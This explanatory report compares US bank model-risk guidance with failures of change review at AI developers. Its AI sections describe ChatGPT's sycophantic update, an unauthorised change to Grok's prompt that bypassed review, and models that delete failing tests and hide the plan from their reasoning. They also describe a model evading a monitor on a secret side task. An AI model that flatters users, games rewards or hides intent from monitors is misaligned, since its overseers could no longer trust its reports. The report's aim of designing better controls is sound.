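The clarification came 14 years after the original guidance. The misreading probably lasted because it hurt only the banks that paid for the extra work. An examiner who asked for too much validation was unlikely to get into trouble, and a consultant who sold yearly validations had no reason to point out that they were optional.

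### Signs of box-ticking

Bankers call a check "box-ticking" when it produces a record and has no other effect. People also use the word to dismiss any control they find annoying, so the label needs a test. An outsider with access to a bank's files could look for four signs that a check is box-ticking.

| Sign | Where to look | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Validations change nothing | Models changed or restricted after a finding | The quants fix defects before the formal report |
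| Documents close findings | Whether the code, data or use of the model changed when the finding closed | The defect really was a missing document |
| Depth is unrelated to risk | Validators' hours on each model, compared with the money that depends on it | A small model is unusually hard to test |
| Staff argue over whether something is a model | Time spent on classification, and tools removed from the inventory | The tool really is simple arithmetic |

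The first sign means little when a bank has done only a few reviews. If one model in twenty has a defect worth fixing, 20 competent reviews have about a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of finding nothing, while 200 have about a 1 in 28,000 chance. A bank with 200 clean reviews either has exceptionally good quants or has validators who aren't really looking.

Several cases show these signs. At JPMorgan in 2012, the validators required the office to automate its spreadsheets but accepted a promise and never checked whether it had done so. In the Federal Reserve's 2014–15 stress test, nine of the ten reviewers interviewed had met obstacles, but only three had mentioned any in their reports. The Arizona Banker reported in 2016 that banks with model risk groups were still failing examinations on validation. In the RMA surveys, the share of banks that listed their AI tools in the model inventory fell from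 90% in 2022 to 66% in 2024. Banks may have sensibly removed trivial tools, or they may have classified tools as something else to avoid validation.

*Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026), an opinion article in American Banker, described controls that existed on paper but provided no challenge. The law firm Davis Polk wrote that examiners had long treated the 2011 guidance as if it had the force of law, and that people widely viewed it as too prescriptive yet unclear in important places. A bank that expects examiners to check its work against a document will produce whatever they can check, and it is easier to check that a file is complete than that its argument is good.

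This evidence shows that box-ticking happened, including inside the Federal Reserve, but not how common it was. The surveys counted inventories and staff, and the lawyers and consultants were describing their clients' complaints.

### The value of checks that find nothing

The best defence of routine validation is that its successes are invisible. AXA Rosenberg's clients lost $216.8 million because two programmers forgot to convert decimals to percentages. If an independent reviewer had caught the mistake in 2007, the firm would have recorded a short finding and a one-line correction, and nobody would have known how much money the review had saved.

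Suppose a bank validates 200 minor models a year at $10,000 each, which costs $2 million. If one validation in 500 prevents a loss of $5 million, the programme saves an average of $2 million a year and pays for itself. But in two years out of three it prevents no loss. A manager looking at one of those years would see $2 million spent on 200 reports that made no difference, and would be tempted to cut the budget. Developers may also take more care if they know somebody will check their work, which leaves fewer errors for validators to find and even less evidence that validation works.

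This argument is sound, but people could also use it to defend a useless control, which would find nothing either. A bank can test whether its validation works by planting known errors in copies of its models and counting how many the validators find. If they find nine out of ten, their clean reports are reassuring, but if they find only two, the validation is mostly paperwork.

The money-laundering example also shows that slow validation can do harm. A slow check on a lending model delays a better model, and a slow check on an alert threshold gives criminals time. The right amount of validation therefore depends on the harm from delay as well as the harm from model errors, and the 2011 guidance dealt mainly with errors.

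### The 2011 and 2026 texts compared

The Federal Reserve, OCC and FDIC jointly issued the new guidance on 17 April 2026. Its seven short parts describe what sound practice "generally" involves, whereas the previous guidance often described what banks should do.

| Subject | 2011 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What a model is | A quantitative method that turns data into estimates using theories and assumptions | A complex method of that kind; simple arithmetic and rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it do not count |
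| Which banks | All sizes, in proportion; from 2017, FDIC-supervised banks generally above $1 billion | Mainly banks above $30 billion |
| Effective challenge | Incentives, competence and influence | Expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and standing |
| Elements of validation | Conceptual soundness, monitoring, outcomes analysis | The same three |
| Use before validation | Temporary exceptions, under controls | Possible in some circumstances, such as an urgent business need, under controls |
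| Regular review | Every model at least once a year | No set interval |
| Material changes | Validate before using the changed model | No separate clause |
| Independence of validators | Generally people with no responsibility for the model and no stake in the result | Quality depends on the rigour of the review rather than on organisational structure |
| Power to restrict a model's use | Given explicitly to control staff | Given to nobody by name |
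| Changes to code | Only approved people, with an auditable log | No clause |
| Documentation | Clear enough for people unfamiliar with the model | "Adequate" |
| Internal audit | Assesses the whole system | The same, where audit is part of the bank's arrangements |

The agencies kept effective challenge nearly intact. They still want objective experts who can get a model changed, and they now apply effective challenge to a model's whole life, from development to monitoring. They also kept the three elements of validation but expect less for each. For conceptual soundness, they now accept that comparing a model with others, or measuring how it uses its inputs, may be more practical than examining its theory. This suits machine-learning models, which often have little theory to examine.

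The agencies also relaxed their guidance on outcomes analysis. In 2011 they insisted that tests on data set aside during development were no substitute for back-testing on a later period. They now list both development testing and back-testing as forms that outcomes analysis can take. A bank could read this as permission to rely on the developers' own tests. The validator in the earlier lending example would then have lost her best evidence, because only later customers' defaults showed that the model failed on borrowers from the price-comparison website.

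Some of the loosening directly addresses the complaints about paperwork. The rule that flags $8,000 in cash applies no statistical theory, so it falls outside the new definition, and the bank no longer has to debate whether it is a model. A machine-learning program that ranks the alerts by suspicion would still be a model. The agencies also explained how a bank can judge a model's materiality from the business that depends on it and the purpose it serves. If the bank deems a model immaterial, it may only need to identify it and watch for changes that would make it material.

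This could free a lot of time. The invented team of 30 validators described earlier had about 166 full validations a year, about 46 of them on bottom-tier models. If the bank deemed all of those models immaterial, the team would have about 120 validations a year and 12 weeks for each instead of nearly nine. The gain depends on the bank putting the right models in the bottom tier, and nobody outside the bank has to approve its choices.

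The 2026 rewrite changed the rules on independence less than it seems. Management Solutions' *Revised Guide on Model Risk Management* notes the new emphasis on the quality of a review over strict organisational independence, but the agencies had already said in 2011 that independence was not an end in itself. The rewrite dropped the default that validators should have no responsibility for the model they check. The agencies still mention conflicts of interest between development and validation groups, but leave banks to deal with them.

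The clause on urgent use is a bigger concern. The agencies ask a bank that uses a model before validation to consider the model's limitations, tell the people affected, and limit or monitor its use. They set no deadline for finishing the validation. JPMorgan's chief investment office could have claimed an urgent business need in January 2012, because its temporary risk limit was about to expire. The new text would have called for limits on the model's use, which might have helped, but the 2011 text already called for them.

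### What dropped out

The 2026 guidance has no equivalent of the 2011 sentence on change control. Banks have other reasons to control their code, including cybersecurity and accurate accounts, so few large ones are likely to delete their logs. But a validator who finds that a quant can edit a live model without leaving a record can no longer cite a line in the model guidance against it. The agencies also removed the clause on material changes. They now treat the frequency and scope of changes as one of several factors in when a bank validates, so a bank has to decide for itself whether a changed model needs a new validation before use.

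These removals are hard to explain as cuts to paperwork, because a log takes little effort once a bank keeps its models in a repository, and it takes up none of the validators' time. The EBA revised its own rules in the same year. It shortened the list of changes that need permission, but kept the numerical thresholds and added a rule against splitting changes. The US agencies never had thresholds, and they also withdrew the general principle.

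The 2026 rewrite also removed the explicit power of control staff to restrict a model's use. It keeps the idea that challengers need enough standing to get a model changed, and it lists limits on use among the controls a bank might apply. In a bank with a strong risk function, the result may be the same. But where the head of lending outranks the head of validation, the old text gave the validator explicit wording to cite to the chief executive.

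The agencies also promised that non-compliance with the guidance would not lead to supervisory criticism. In a footnote, however, they reserved the right to act on violations of law and on unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk, which Davis Polk called a backstop. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) states that non-compliance "alone" would bring no criticism, which is closer to the footnote.

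The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell described the revision as a shift towards a more flexible, principles-based approach. Flexibility works well for a bank that wants to validate its models and knows how. The 2011 text also helped people inside banks who wanted more checking than their managers did, and its replacement gives them much less to quote. It will take years to see whether this leads to more model failures, because a bank that stops reviewing a model this year may not face a recession that exposes the model's flaws until much later.

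### Why generative AI was left out

The agencies excluded generative AI, which produces text, images or code, and agentic AI, which takes actions such as sending payments. They explained in a footnote that these systems are "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks were to decide how to control them through their general risk management. The guidance still covered other machine-learning models.

The exclusion has a technical basis. A lending model gives the same applicant the same score each time, and a year later the bank knows who defaulted. A chatbot may answer the same question in different words on different days, and there may be no single correct answer to compare with. The vendor may also replace the underlying model without involving the bank.

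Suppose a bank wants to show that its chatbot misstates fees in fewer than one answer in 1,000. If a tester checks 3,000 answers and finds no errors, the bank can be about 95% confident that the chatbot meets this standard, because a chatbot with an error rate of one in 1,000 would pass the test only about 5% of the time (0.999³⁰⁰⁰). If the vendor updates the model every month and the bank repeats the test each time, testers must check 36,000 answers a year. At two minutes each, that takes 1,200 hours to test for one type of error in one product. A chatbot with an error rate of one in 1,000 would still give about 2,000 wrong answers in every 2 million.

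The need for different methods does not justify having no guidance. For more than six months after April 2026, US banks had federal advice on validating a simple formula for predicting loan defaults but no model guidance for a system that could talk to customers or move money. The American Banker opinion article objected that bankers had to sort out the questions themselves. It cited a report that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, but that figure covers the whole economy and is weak evidence about banks. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* (Stanley, 2026) accepted that the technology was moving too fast for definitive guidance but argued that banks still had to face its risks.

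Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, separately called for an assessment of whether supervisors' guidance on AI was "fit for the future", as the law firm Goodwin reported in *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026). The Federal Reserve had helped write the exclusion weeks earlier.

In April the agencies promised a request for information on model risk and banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI, "in the near future". It was still only planned in May, according to the law firm Orrick (2026), and does not appear to have come out by early December. Around then, the FDIC published a separate request about its examinations of banks' computer systems. FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* reported that the FDIC wanted to know how examiners could tell unsafe adoption of technology from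 properly controlled experiments. The FDIC also suggested that banks might need freedom to test and improve new tools before putting them into critical systems, and research teams at AI developers would ask for the same freedom.

### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC first acted alone. On 4 November 2026 it issued Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence* (2026), with a framework to help its examiners evaluate banks' use of "super intelligence", a phrase from a Trump administration executive order. The OCC (2026) defined it as the technologies previously called artificial intelligence, together with their "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". For practical purposes, the term means AI. The OCC added that the April guidance still covers AI that is neither generative nor agentic, so the new framework applies mostly to the systems that the April guidance excluded.

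The framework has sixteen components, grouped under purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance. Its main principle is that controls could become stricter as the consequences of failure grow. The OCC told examiners to focus more on what a system is allowed to do and how closely people supervise it than on how advanced it is. In its example, a simple rule-based agent that can initiate transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents.

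This corrects a gap in the April definition, which excludes rule-based software with no statistical theory behind it. The payment agent in the OCC's example could therefore fall outside the model guidance however much money it moved. Under the November framework, an examiner would start from the money the agent moves. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* (2026), described four illustrative risk tiers. The lowest is for tools that people fully control and that expose no sensitive data, and the highest is for partly or fully autonomous systems that could seriously affect customers or the bank's finances. The OCC did not set a scoring formula or fixed controls for the tiers.

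The framework also brings back the idea of a material change. According to another law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank may assess a use of AI and document its purpose and limits before deployment and after a material change. The OCC's framework is therefore more explicit about changes to a chatbot than the April guidance is about changes to a lending model.

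For validation, the OCC adapted the existing principles. How much, how often and how independently a bank checks a system may depend on the consequences of failure, how fast the system changes, how much its answers vary, and whether an outside company keeps updating it. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) reported the OCC's view that traditional validation at a single point in time may be insufficient when updates, new instructions or a vendor's modifications change a system's behaviour. The alternative is continued testing, and Greenberg Traurig's list of tests includes deliberately attacking the system and using one AI model to grade another's answers. Grading by a second model is easy enough to run every day, but the agencies' 2011 warning about benchmarks applies, because two models trained on similar text may share a mistake.

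The framework also warns against box-ticking. A person who supervises an AI system needs the knowledge, information, time and authority to reject what it proposes. The National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks' Use of "Super Intelligence"* took this to mean that clicking a button to approve an action is not necessarily meaningful oversight. If an employee must approve 400 payments in an eight-hour day, each gets at most 72 seconds, even without breaks. That might be enough to spot a wrong currency but not a forged invoice. For such cases, the framework also points to controls that do not depend on anyone's attention. A rate limit of 50 payments an hour, each capped at $5,000, would limit the loss from a faulty agent to $250,000 an hour, and a kill switch lets staff stop the agent.

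The framework sets no new requirements. It guides only the OCC's own examiners, and banks need not use it to assess themselves. The OCC expects to update it regularly. Two days before the framework appeared, the OCC and FDIC's narrower rule on matters requiring attention took effect, and a process defect alone is generally no longer enough to justify one. An examiner who thinks a bank's human approvals are a formality may therefore be able to use the framework to question them but not to make a formal finding. FedScoop reported that Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to all three agencies in November, urging them to rescind policies that curb examiners' powers and arguing that these left banks more exposed to cyber attacks.

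Its most practical effect may come through contracts. Banks buy much of their generative AI from outside companies, and the OCC's framework raises the question of whether a vendor must warn the bank before making a material change to its model. If the contract requires that warning, the bank must hear about a change in time to test it, roughly as a supervisor does under the EU's two-month notice. The AI developer must also decide which of its changes are material, which requires someone there to keep track of them.

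## Three failures of change review at AI developers

In 2025 and 2026, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic each admitted that a change they had not intended, or later regretted, had got past their checks. OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users. Somebody at xAI rewrote the instructions of a live chatbot. Anthropic's reward code received information the company had meant to withhold, and OpenAI later found the same mistake in its own training. Senate staff could check JPMorgan's account of its losses against the bank's emails, but readers mostly have to take the AI companies' word for what happened. Their admissions are embarrassing enough to be believable on the main facts.

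### How ChatGPT learned to flatter

GPT-4o was the model behind ChatGPT in early 2025, and OpenAI updated its personality and helpfulness every few months. In each update, staff trained the model on examples of good answers and then used reinforcement learning with several reward signals. Each signal scores one quality of an answer, such as whether it is correct, safe or popular with users. The weight on each signal affects what the model learns.

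According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April 2025 update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

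An invented example shows how this can happen. A user describes a poor business plan, and the model can be candid or flattering. The main signal scores the candid answer 0.3 points higher. Developers add three new signals, each with 15% of the total weight, and each scores the flattering answer 0.5 points higher. (OpenAI's changes were not all reward signals, so this is a simplification.)

| New signals added | Weight left for the main signal | Candid answer's lead |
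|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | +0.30 |
| One | 85% | +0.18 |
| Two | 70% | +0.06 |
| Three | 55% | −0.06 |

When a researcher tests each signal separately, the candid answer wins every time, but training with all three together favours flattery. The Federal Reserve and OCC warned banks about this in 2011, when they advised validators to change several inputs at once.

### The tests that passed and the testers who objected

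OpenAI tested the combined model before releasing it. Automated evaluations of the model's skills and behaviour generally looked good. Safety evaluations, which could block a release, mostly covered harm by malicious users. In an A/B test, a small number of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. But no release test measured sycophancy, meaning flattery and undue agreement, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged the behaviour.

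The user trial was also weaker evidence than it looked. OpenAI had just trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and its trials measure the same kind of ratings, along with preferences between answers and patterns of use. A model that has learned to please users will do well in a trial that measures whether users are pleased. A bank would have the same problem if it tested a lending model on the borrowers its quants had used to build it.

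OpenAI also has experienced model designers talk to each new model before release. Some of them were concerned about the change in tone and style, and some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Nobody had explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy. The metrics were good, and OpenAI released the update despite these concerns because users in the trial had responded well. It later called the release the wrong decision.

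The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that the model was behaving badly, such as by validating users' doubts and urging impulsive actions. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to a deployed model. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quoted Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI model designer, as saying that the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects, so training may not have been the only cause.

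### Did the testers lack influence?

Under the 2011 bank guidance, effective challenge required incentives, competence and influence. OpenAI's testers were competent enough to notice that something had changed. Their influence is harder to judge from one overruled objection, since the company did consider it and the guidance didn't require banks to accept every objection. The agencies suggested looking for a pattern of cases in which a bank changed a model because of validation.

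OpenAI's remedy suggests that the main weakness was nonetheless testers' lack of influence. Before April, a failed safety evaluation could stop a release, while a tester's doubts about the model's character were one consideration among several. Afterwards, the company committed to blocking releases over problems such as deception, unreliability or personality, even if the only evidence was qualitative and the user trial looked good. That commitment would have been largely unnecessary if testers had already had enough influence.

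The testers' complaint, "slightly off", was also too vague for a manager to know what to fix or how to check the repair. A bank validator would have had to turn it into a finding with a severity, an owner and a deadline, and somebody would probably then have asked exactly how the model's tone had changed.

A sycophancy test would have been the most direct control. Suppose testers write 300 questions in which the user seeks approval and put them to the old and new models. Reading all 600 answers at two minutes each would take 20 hours. If the old model flatters in 10% of its answers and the new one in 20%, the gap is about 3.5 standard errors, too large to attribute to chance. Writing the questions might take a week, and OpenAI could reuse them. The second control, holding a release until someone has investigated the testers' doubts, would have delayed a non-urgent update by a few days.

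OpenAI said on 2 May that it was adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, offer some users an early "alpha" version and explain even minor updates publicly. OpenAI made these commitments within days of the rollback, so they do not show how well the new checks work.

OpenAI had expected the update to be fairly subtle and hadn't announced it. Its mistake was to judge the update's size by what staff meant it to do, before anyone had measured what it did. The company also concluded that there is no such thing as a "small" launch. That lesson is understandable but too broad to guide a review process, because a team that treats every change as large has no basis for deciding which ones deserve the most scrutiny.

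### Grok's system prompt

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, somebody changed the system prompt that xAI's chatbot, Grok, used on the social network X. The new text directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, according to an xAI statement quoted by VentureBeat. Grok's replies that week included theories about "white genocide" in South Africa. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reports that xAI called the change unauthorised and admitted that somebody had circumvented its review process for prompt changes.

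This change was to a deployed instruction, not to Grok's parameters, training data or reward code, and xAI undid the damage by restoring the old text. A fault in reward code is much harder to undo, because the code has already changed the model's parameters by the time anyone deletes it. The case is still relevant because a review rule that staff can bypass for a prompt is unlikely to be any stronger for a training configuration.

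It was also the second such incident in three months. In February, Grok had temporarily refused to use sources saying that Elon Musk, xAI's founder, or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Fortune (2025) reported that Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder, told users an employee had changed the prompt without asking anyone for confirmation. He added that the employee had come from OpenAI and hadn't yet fully absorbed xAI's culture.

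That explanation concerned the employee and did not address the access problem. A bank validator would have asked why the system accepted a change that only one person had seen, and would have recorded that weakness as a finding. If xAI had fixed it in February, the change in May would have been much harder to make.

The necessary control is software that blocks a new prompt until a second person has approved its exact text. xAI had a review process, but its live system, like Two Sigma's parameter store, evidently accepted unreviewed changes. A program could also compare the live prompt with the approved one every minute and restore the approved version if they differ. Engineers could probably build both in a few days. If staff change the prompt 20 times a week and each review takes 15 minutes, reviews would take five hours a week. Someone would also need to be on call at night to approve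 emergency changes.

xAI announced three measures. It would add checks so that employees could not modify the prompt without review, publish its system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and set up a team to watch around the clock for bad answers that automated systems had missed, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reported. The first measure is the control that would have stopped the May change. The monitoring team can only shorten an incident that has already begun.

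Publishing the prompts is a good way to catch some changes. Users caught the February change because they could read the prompt, and xAI reverted it. But someone who can bypass review may also be able to alter the live prompt and leave the published copy alone. Outsiders would then have to notice the change from Grok's behaviour, as they did in May. Publication is a strong control only if the live system takes its prompt directly from the published file, and outsiders cannot easily confirm that it does.

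### Why developers keep reward code away from a model's reasoning

Many AI models now write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they answer. A model that is about to cheat on a task may write down its plan first, which gives developers a chance to catch it by having a person or a second model read the text. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) stated that monitoring this text can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. But *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, warned that the advantage may be fragile under different training procedures.

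One procedure that might destroy it is rewarding or penalising the reasoning itself. Suppose again that a model has to repair a faulty program and the reward code gives up to 10 points.

| What the model does | What its reasoning contains | Score from the result alone | Score when the reward code also sees the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs the fault | A plan to repair it | 10 | 10 |
| Deletes the failing tests | A plan to delete them | 10 | 2 |
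| Deletes the failing tests | Nothing about the tests | 10 | 10 |

In the third column, cheating is rewarded, but the model has no reason to hide it. In the fourth, the model can raise its score either by cheating less or by leaving its plan to cheat out of its reasoning. Developers want the model to cheat less, but it may hide the plan instead.

Suppose a model cheats in 100 of 1,000 attempts and mentions the cheating in its reasoning in 80 of those 100. After developers train on the reasoning, the model still cheats in 100 attempts but mentions it in only 20. A monitor that reads the reasoning would report a 75% fall in cheating, although the model cheats as often as before. Developers therefore try to keep the reasoning out of the reward calculation. In December 2025, Anthropic added a note to the system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (the report on tests and risks published with the model),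 stating that it had continued its practice of not training on the reasoning (Anthropic, 2025).

### Anthropic's 8%

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) disclosed that reward code had access to the reasoning of its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes (single attempts at a task). Anthropic attributed this to a technical error that affected training on operating a computer through its screen, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics problems. The same error had affected the earlier models Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic did not describe how staff had found it.

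Anthropic staff reviewed training tasks before using them. They checked for instructions that didn't match the scoring and for ways to earn reward by cheating, and fixed many faults. But a task can be free of both problems and still pass the model's reasoning to the reward code.

Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* ("CoT" is short for chain of thought) described two earlier exposures. A separate error in Opus 4.6 had exposed fewer than 0.01% of samples, concentrated near the end of training. Claude Opus 4's reasoning had also been open to scoring, apparently because Anthropic had not decided whether to avoid this. Redwood, an AI safety research group, argued that Anthropic should have reworked its process after the first Opus 4.6 error so that such an error could not happen again.

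Redwood speculated that many groups had built training tasks in parallel and that nobody was responsible for checking all of them for this fault. If so, the first control would have been a named owner. Redwood also suggested that someone read 100 random examples of the exact text that reached the reward code. If 8% were faulty, the chance of a sample of 100 containing none would be 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 4,000. The reader would have to know that reasoning shouldn't be in that text, and Redwood thought miscommunication about this might have been part of the problem.

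Random reading works much less well for the smaller error. With one faulty sample in 10,000, a reader of 100 samples would have about a 1% chance of finding it and would need to read about 30,000 for a 95% chance. An automatic check suits this case better. It takes a finished episode, changes only the reasoning, and reruns the reward code. If the score moves by more than its normal random variation, the reward code has access to the reasoning. Bank validators do the same when they change one input to a lending model and watch the output. Running the check on every training task before use would also mean that finding the error doesn't depend on which samples a reader happens to draw.

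Redwood estimated that noticing the error in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 should have taken a few person-hours, and that building a fairly reliable process for catching faulty tasks would have taken a couple of person-weeks. These are guesses by outsiders who had not seen Anthropic's systems. Even if they are ten times too low, the effort is small compared with training three models under a rule that the company then discovered it had broken.

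### How much harm the exposure did

Anthropic did not know whether the error had significantly changed Mythos Preview's reasoning, but thought it plausible that the error had some effect on the model's ability to keep secrets. In one test, a model has to complete an ordinary task and a secret side task without a monitor noticing the side task. Among attempts with long written reasoning, Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8% of the time, compared with about 0% for earlier models. The error alone probably doesn't explain the rise, because Opus 4.6 had the same error and Mythos Preview is a much more capable model.

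Redwood doubted that the accidents were the main reason Anthropic's models put less of their thinking into writing than OpenAI's did. Reward code legitimately scores a model's final answers, and Claude models sometimes think in those answers, so training may shape their reasoning anyway. Redwood also pointed out that Anthropic's safety argument did not rely heavily on readable reasoning. Anthropic did not believe that the process errors it had found posed significant risks with this model, but conceded that the same standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable ones.

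Redwood had used the same article to praise OpenAI for apparently keeping its own models' reasoning away from training pressure. OpenAI then built a system to detect such exposure automatically, scanned its past training runs and found some. It shared a draft of its findings with Redwood, which responded in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* (RL is reinforcement learning). During GPT-5.4 Thinking's training, the worst-affected graders (AI models that score answers) saw the reasoning in 1.5% of attempts. Outsiders had taken the lack of a disclosed fault as a sign of good control before OpenAI had scanned for one.

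OpenAI concluded that the exposure probably did little damage. Access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores, and a measure of how well monitors could use the models' reasoning stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI repeated the training of a related model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found no effect on that measure, but it did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

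Redwood's reviewer mostly agreed and said the evidence removed about 80% of the extra worry the news had caused. Part of the remaining doubt was statistical. Two graders that cannot see the reasoning might disagree in 3% of cases because their instructions differ slightly, so a 1% effect from seeing the reasoning could go unnoticed. Even a 1% effect may matter in a very large training run. The reviewer guessed that the run might have used ten trillion tokens, the fragments of text a model processes. If 1.5% of these were open to scoring and the reasoning swayed 1% of the scores, 1.5 billion tokens would be affected.

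The reviewer also saw a small chance, perhaps 3%, that the models had learned to stop mentioning goals such as seeking power, which would have deprived researchers of a warning. Such mentions are rare, so a general measure of readable reasoning could miss their disappearance. Banks' back-tests have the same weakness with rare losses.

The review is a good example of outside challenge with some influence, because OpenAI revised its post to answer Redwood's most important questions. But OpenAI withheld the scale of its reinforcement learning, which is commercially sensitive and which the reviewer considered the most important missing fact. The reviewer thought the post would not convince a reader who assumed the worst about the company. Banks face a similar limit on information about vendors' models.

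### Repairs that arrive after training

OpenAI replaced GPT-4o's faulty update in about a day, but it cannot fix a fault shared by several generations of models that quickly. Anthropic starts a new model's training partly on written reasoning from earlier Claude models, and Redwood reported that OpenAI also sometimes trains new models on older ones' outputs. If an exposed model has learned to leave things out, its successors may copy the habit even after engineers have corrected the reward code. A check before training is therefore much more useful for such faults than a check before release.

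OpenAI has adopted such a check, and Redwood thought it plausible that the detector would reliably prevent a repeat. Anthropic's record is less reassuring. Its next Risk Report came out on 14 August 2026 and covered the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. According to a summary on the investing site Webull, the report estimated that reasoning had leaked into the reward calculation in at least 2.7% of episodes for two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Some of that training may have happened before the April disclosure, so the figure doesn't prove that the repair failed. New controls are meant to bring the rate below 0.1%.

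That target gives Anthropic's reviewers a stated limit on acceptable error, which the Federal Reserve's stress-test validators lacked for years. But it limits average exposure, and the exposure from the Opus 4.6 error near the end of training was well below it. Redwood thought that even this exposure could plausibly have affected the model's behaviour because it came so late. A second limit for the final stage of training would cover that case.

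*Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) welcomed the company's openness and listed other lapses from the same document, including a production run that had trained directly on misaligned behaviour. The Next Web reported that, from May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that block help with biological weapons did not run on conversations with Anthropic's contractors. According to Webull, Anthropic found no evidence of misuse but acknowledged that similar gaps might exist elsewhere. In both the contractor chats and the three kinds of training task, a company-wide rule had failed in one part of the system. Random sampling across the whole system can miss a small part, so a reviewer needs a list of the parts and at least one test from each.

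## Applying the bank controls to one AI training run

This example follows an invented AI developer whose 400 researchers and engineers make about 4,000 changes a month to its training code, data and settings. The company is about to start an eight-week reinforcement learning run, in which a pretrained language model will attempt thousands of tasks, mostly software repair and office work. Staff will use the finished model first, and customers will get it later.

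The bank-style controls cover only this run. Researchers can still try any idea on small models without approval, as long as they work in a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep a model away from the internet and other systems. A change needs review when somebody wants to put it into the registered run. Otherwise, reviewers would have to check every experiment, including the discarded ones. The lending bank drew a similar line between the quant's notebook and the shared repository.

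### The register entry

The developer keeps a register of its large training runs, as a bank keeps an inventory of its models. The entry for this run names the lead researcher as the run's owner. It records the run's purpose, the checkpoint it starts from, the sources of its tasks, the versions of the reward code and graders, the tools the model can use during training, the open findings, and the uses the company has approved. It also lists the older models whose outputs the run trains on. If the developer later finds that one of those models learned an unwanted behavior, the register shows which newer models may have learned it too.

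Bank staff can keep using a model they forgot to put in the inventory. OpenAI has built a register that is harder to ignore. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, a system the company introduced in November 2026. Each research job gets an identity number, and before a model produces output for the job, software checks with Control Room that the job still has permission. Jobs that use AI agents need a link to an approved safety case, a written argument that the work is acceptably safe. If Control Room breaks down, it denies every request.

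Control Room can confirm that a safety case exists but not that it is sound. Still, OpenAI chose a good place for the check. Researchers' own code is scattered and changes constantly, so the company put the check in the software that generates model output, which has far fewer routes to check. The invented developer copies this idea by having its training software load reward code at a single point, where it compares the code's fingerprint with that of the approved version.

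### The list of material changes

The hypothetical developer lists which changes count as material before the run starts, so that nobody has to argue about the definition close to a deadline.

| Part of the run | Material change | Routine change |
|---|---|---|
| Reward code | Partial credit for a half-repaired program | Faster scoring that leaves every score the same |
| Graders | A new grader, or new instructions for an old one | Moving the same grader to other computers |
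| Data sources | Tasks from a new contractor | More tasks of an approved kind from an approved source |
| Safety training | Fewer examples of refusing harmful requests | The same examples in a different order |
| Access rights | A web browser for the model, or permission for another team to edit the reward code | Removing a permission |

The last row covers both what the model can reach and what staff can edit, because a mistake in either can change the run. The owner cannot reclassify a listed change as routine. If the owner claims that a faster version of the scorer leaves every score the same, software can check this by scoring old attempts with both versions.

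### Who checks the run and what powers they need

| Role at a bank | Role in the run | Powers |
|---|---|---|
| Model owner | Lead researcher | Proposes changes and accepts remaining limits in writing |
| Validator | Engineer in a separate assurance group, with no bonus tied to the run | Reads all code, data and stored attempts; blocks changes; pauses the run |
| Model committee | Chief scientist, head of safety and a director | Settles disputes; the lead researcher has no vote |
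| Release team | Two engineers who do not work on the reward code | Installs approved versions, and nobody else can |
| Internal audit | Auditor who reports to the board | Reads every log and interviews staff without their managers |
| Bank examiner | Nobody | Would need access to the files and authority to demand repairs |

The checker also needs her own computing time. The lending bank's validator could refit the whole model, but nobody is going to repeat an eight-week training run just to check it. If the run uses 10,000 processors, a trial on 1,000 processors for three days uses about half a per cent as much computing. The checker can run several such trials, but they could all miss a fault that appears only late in training.

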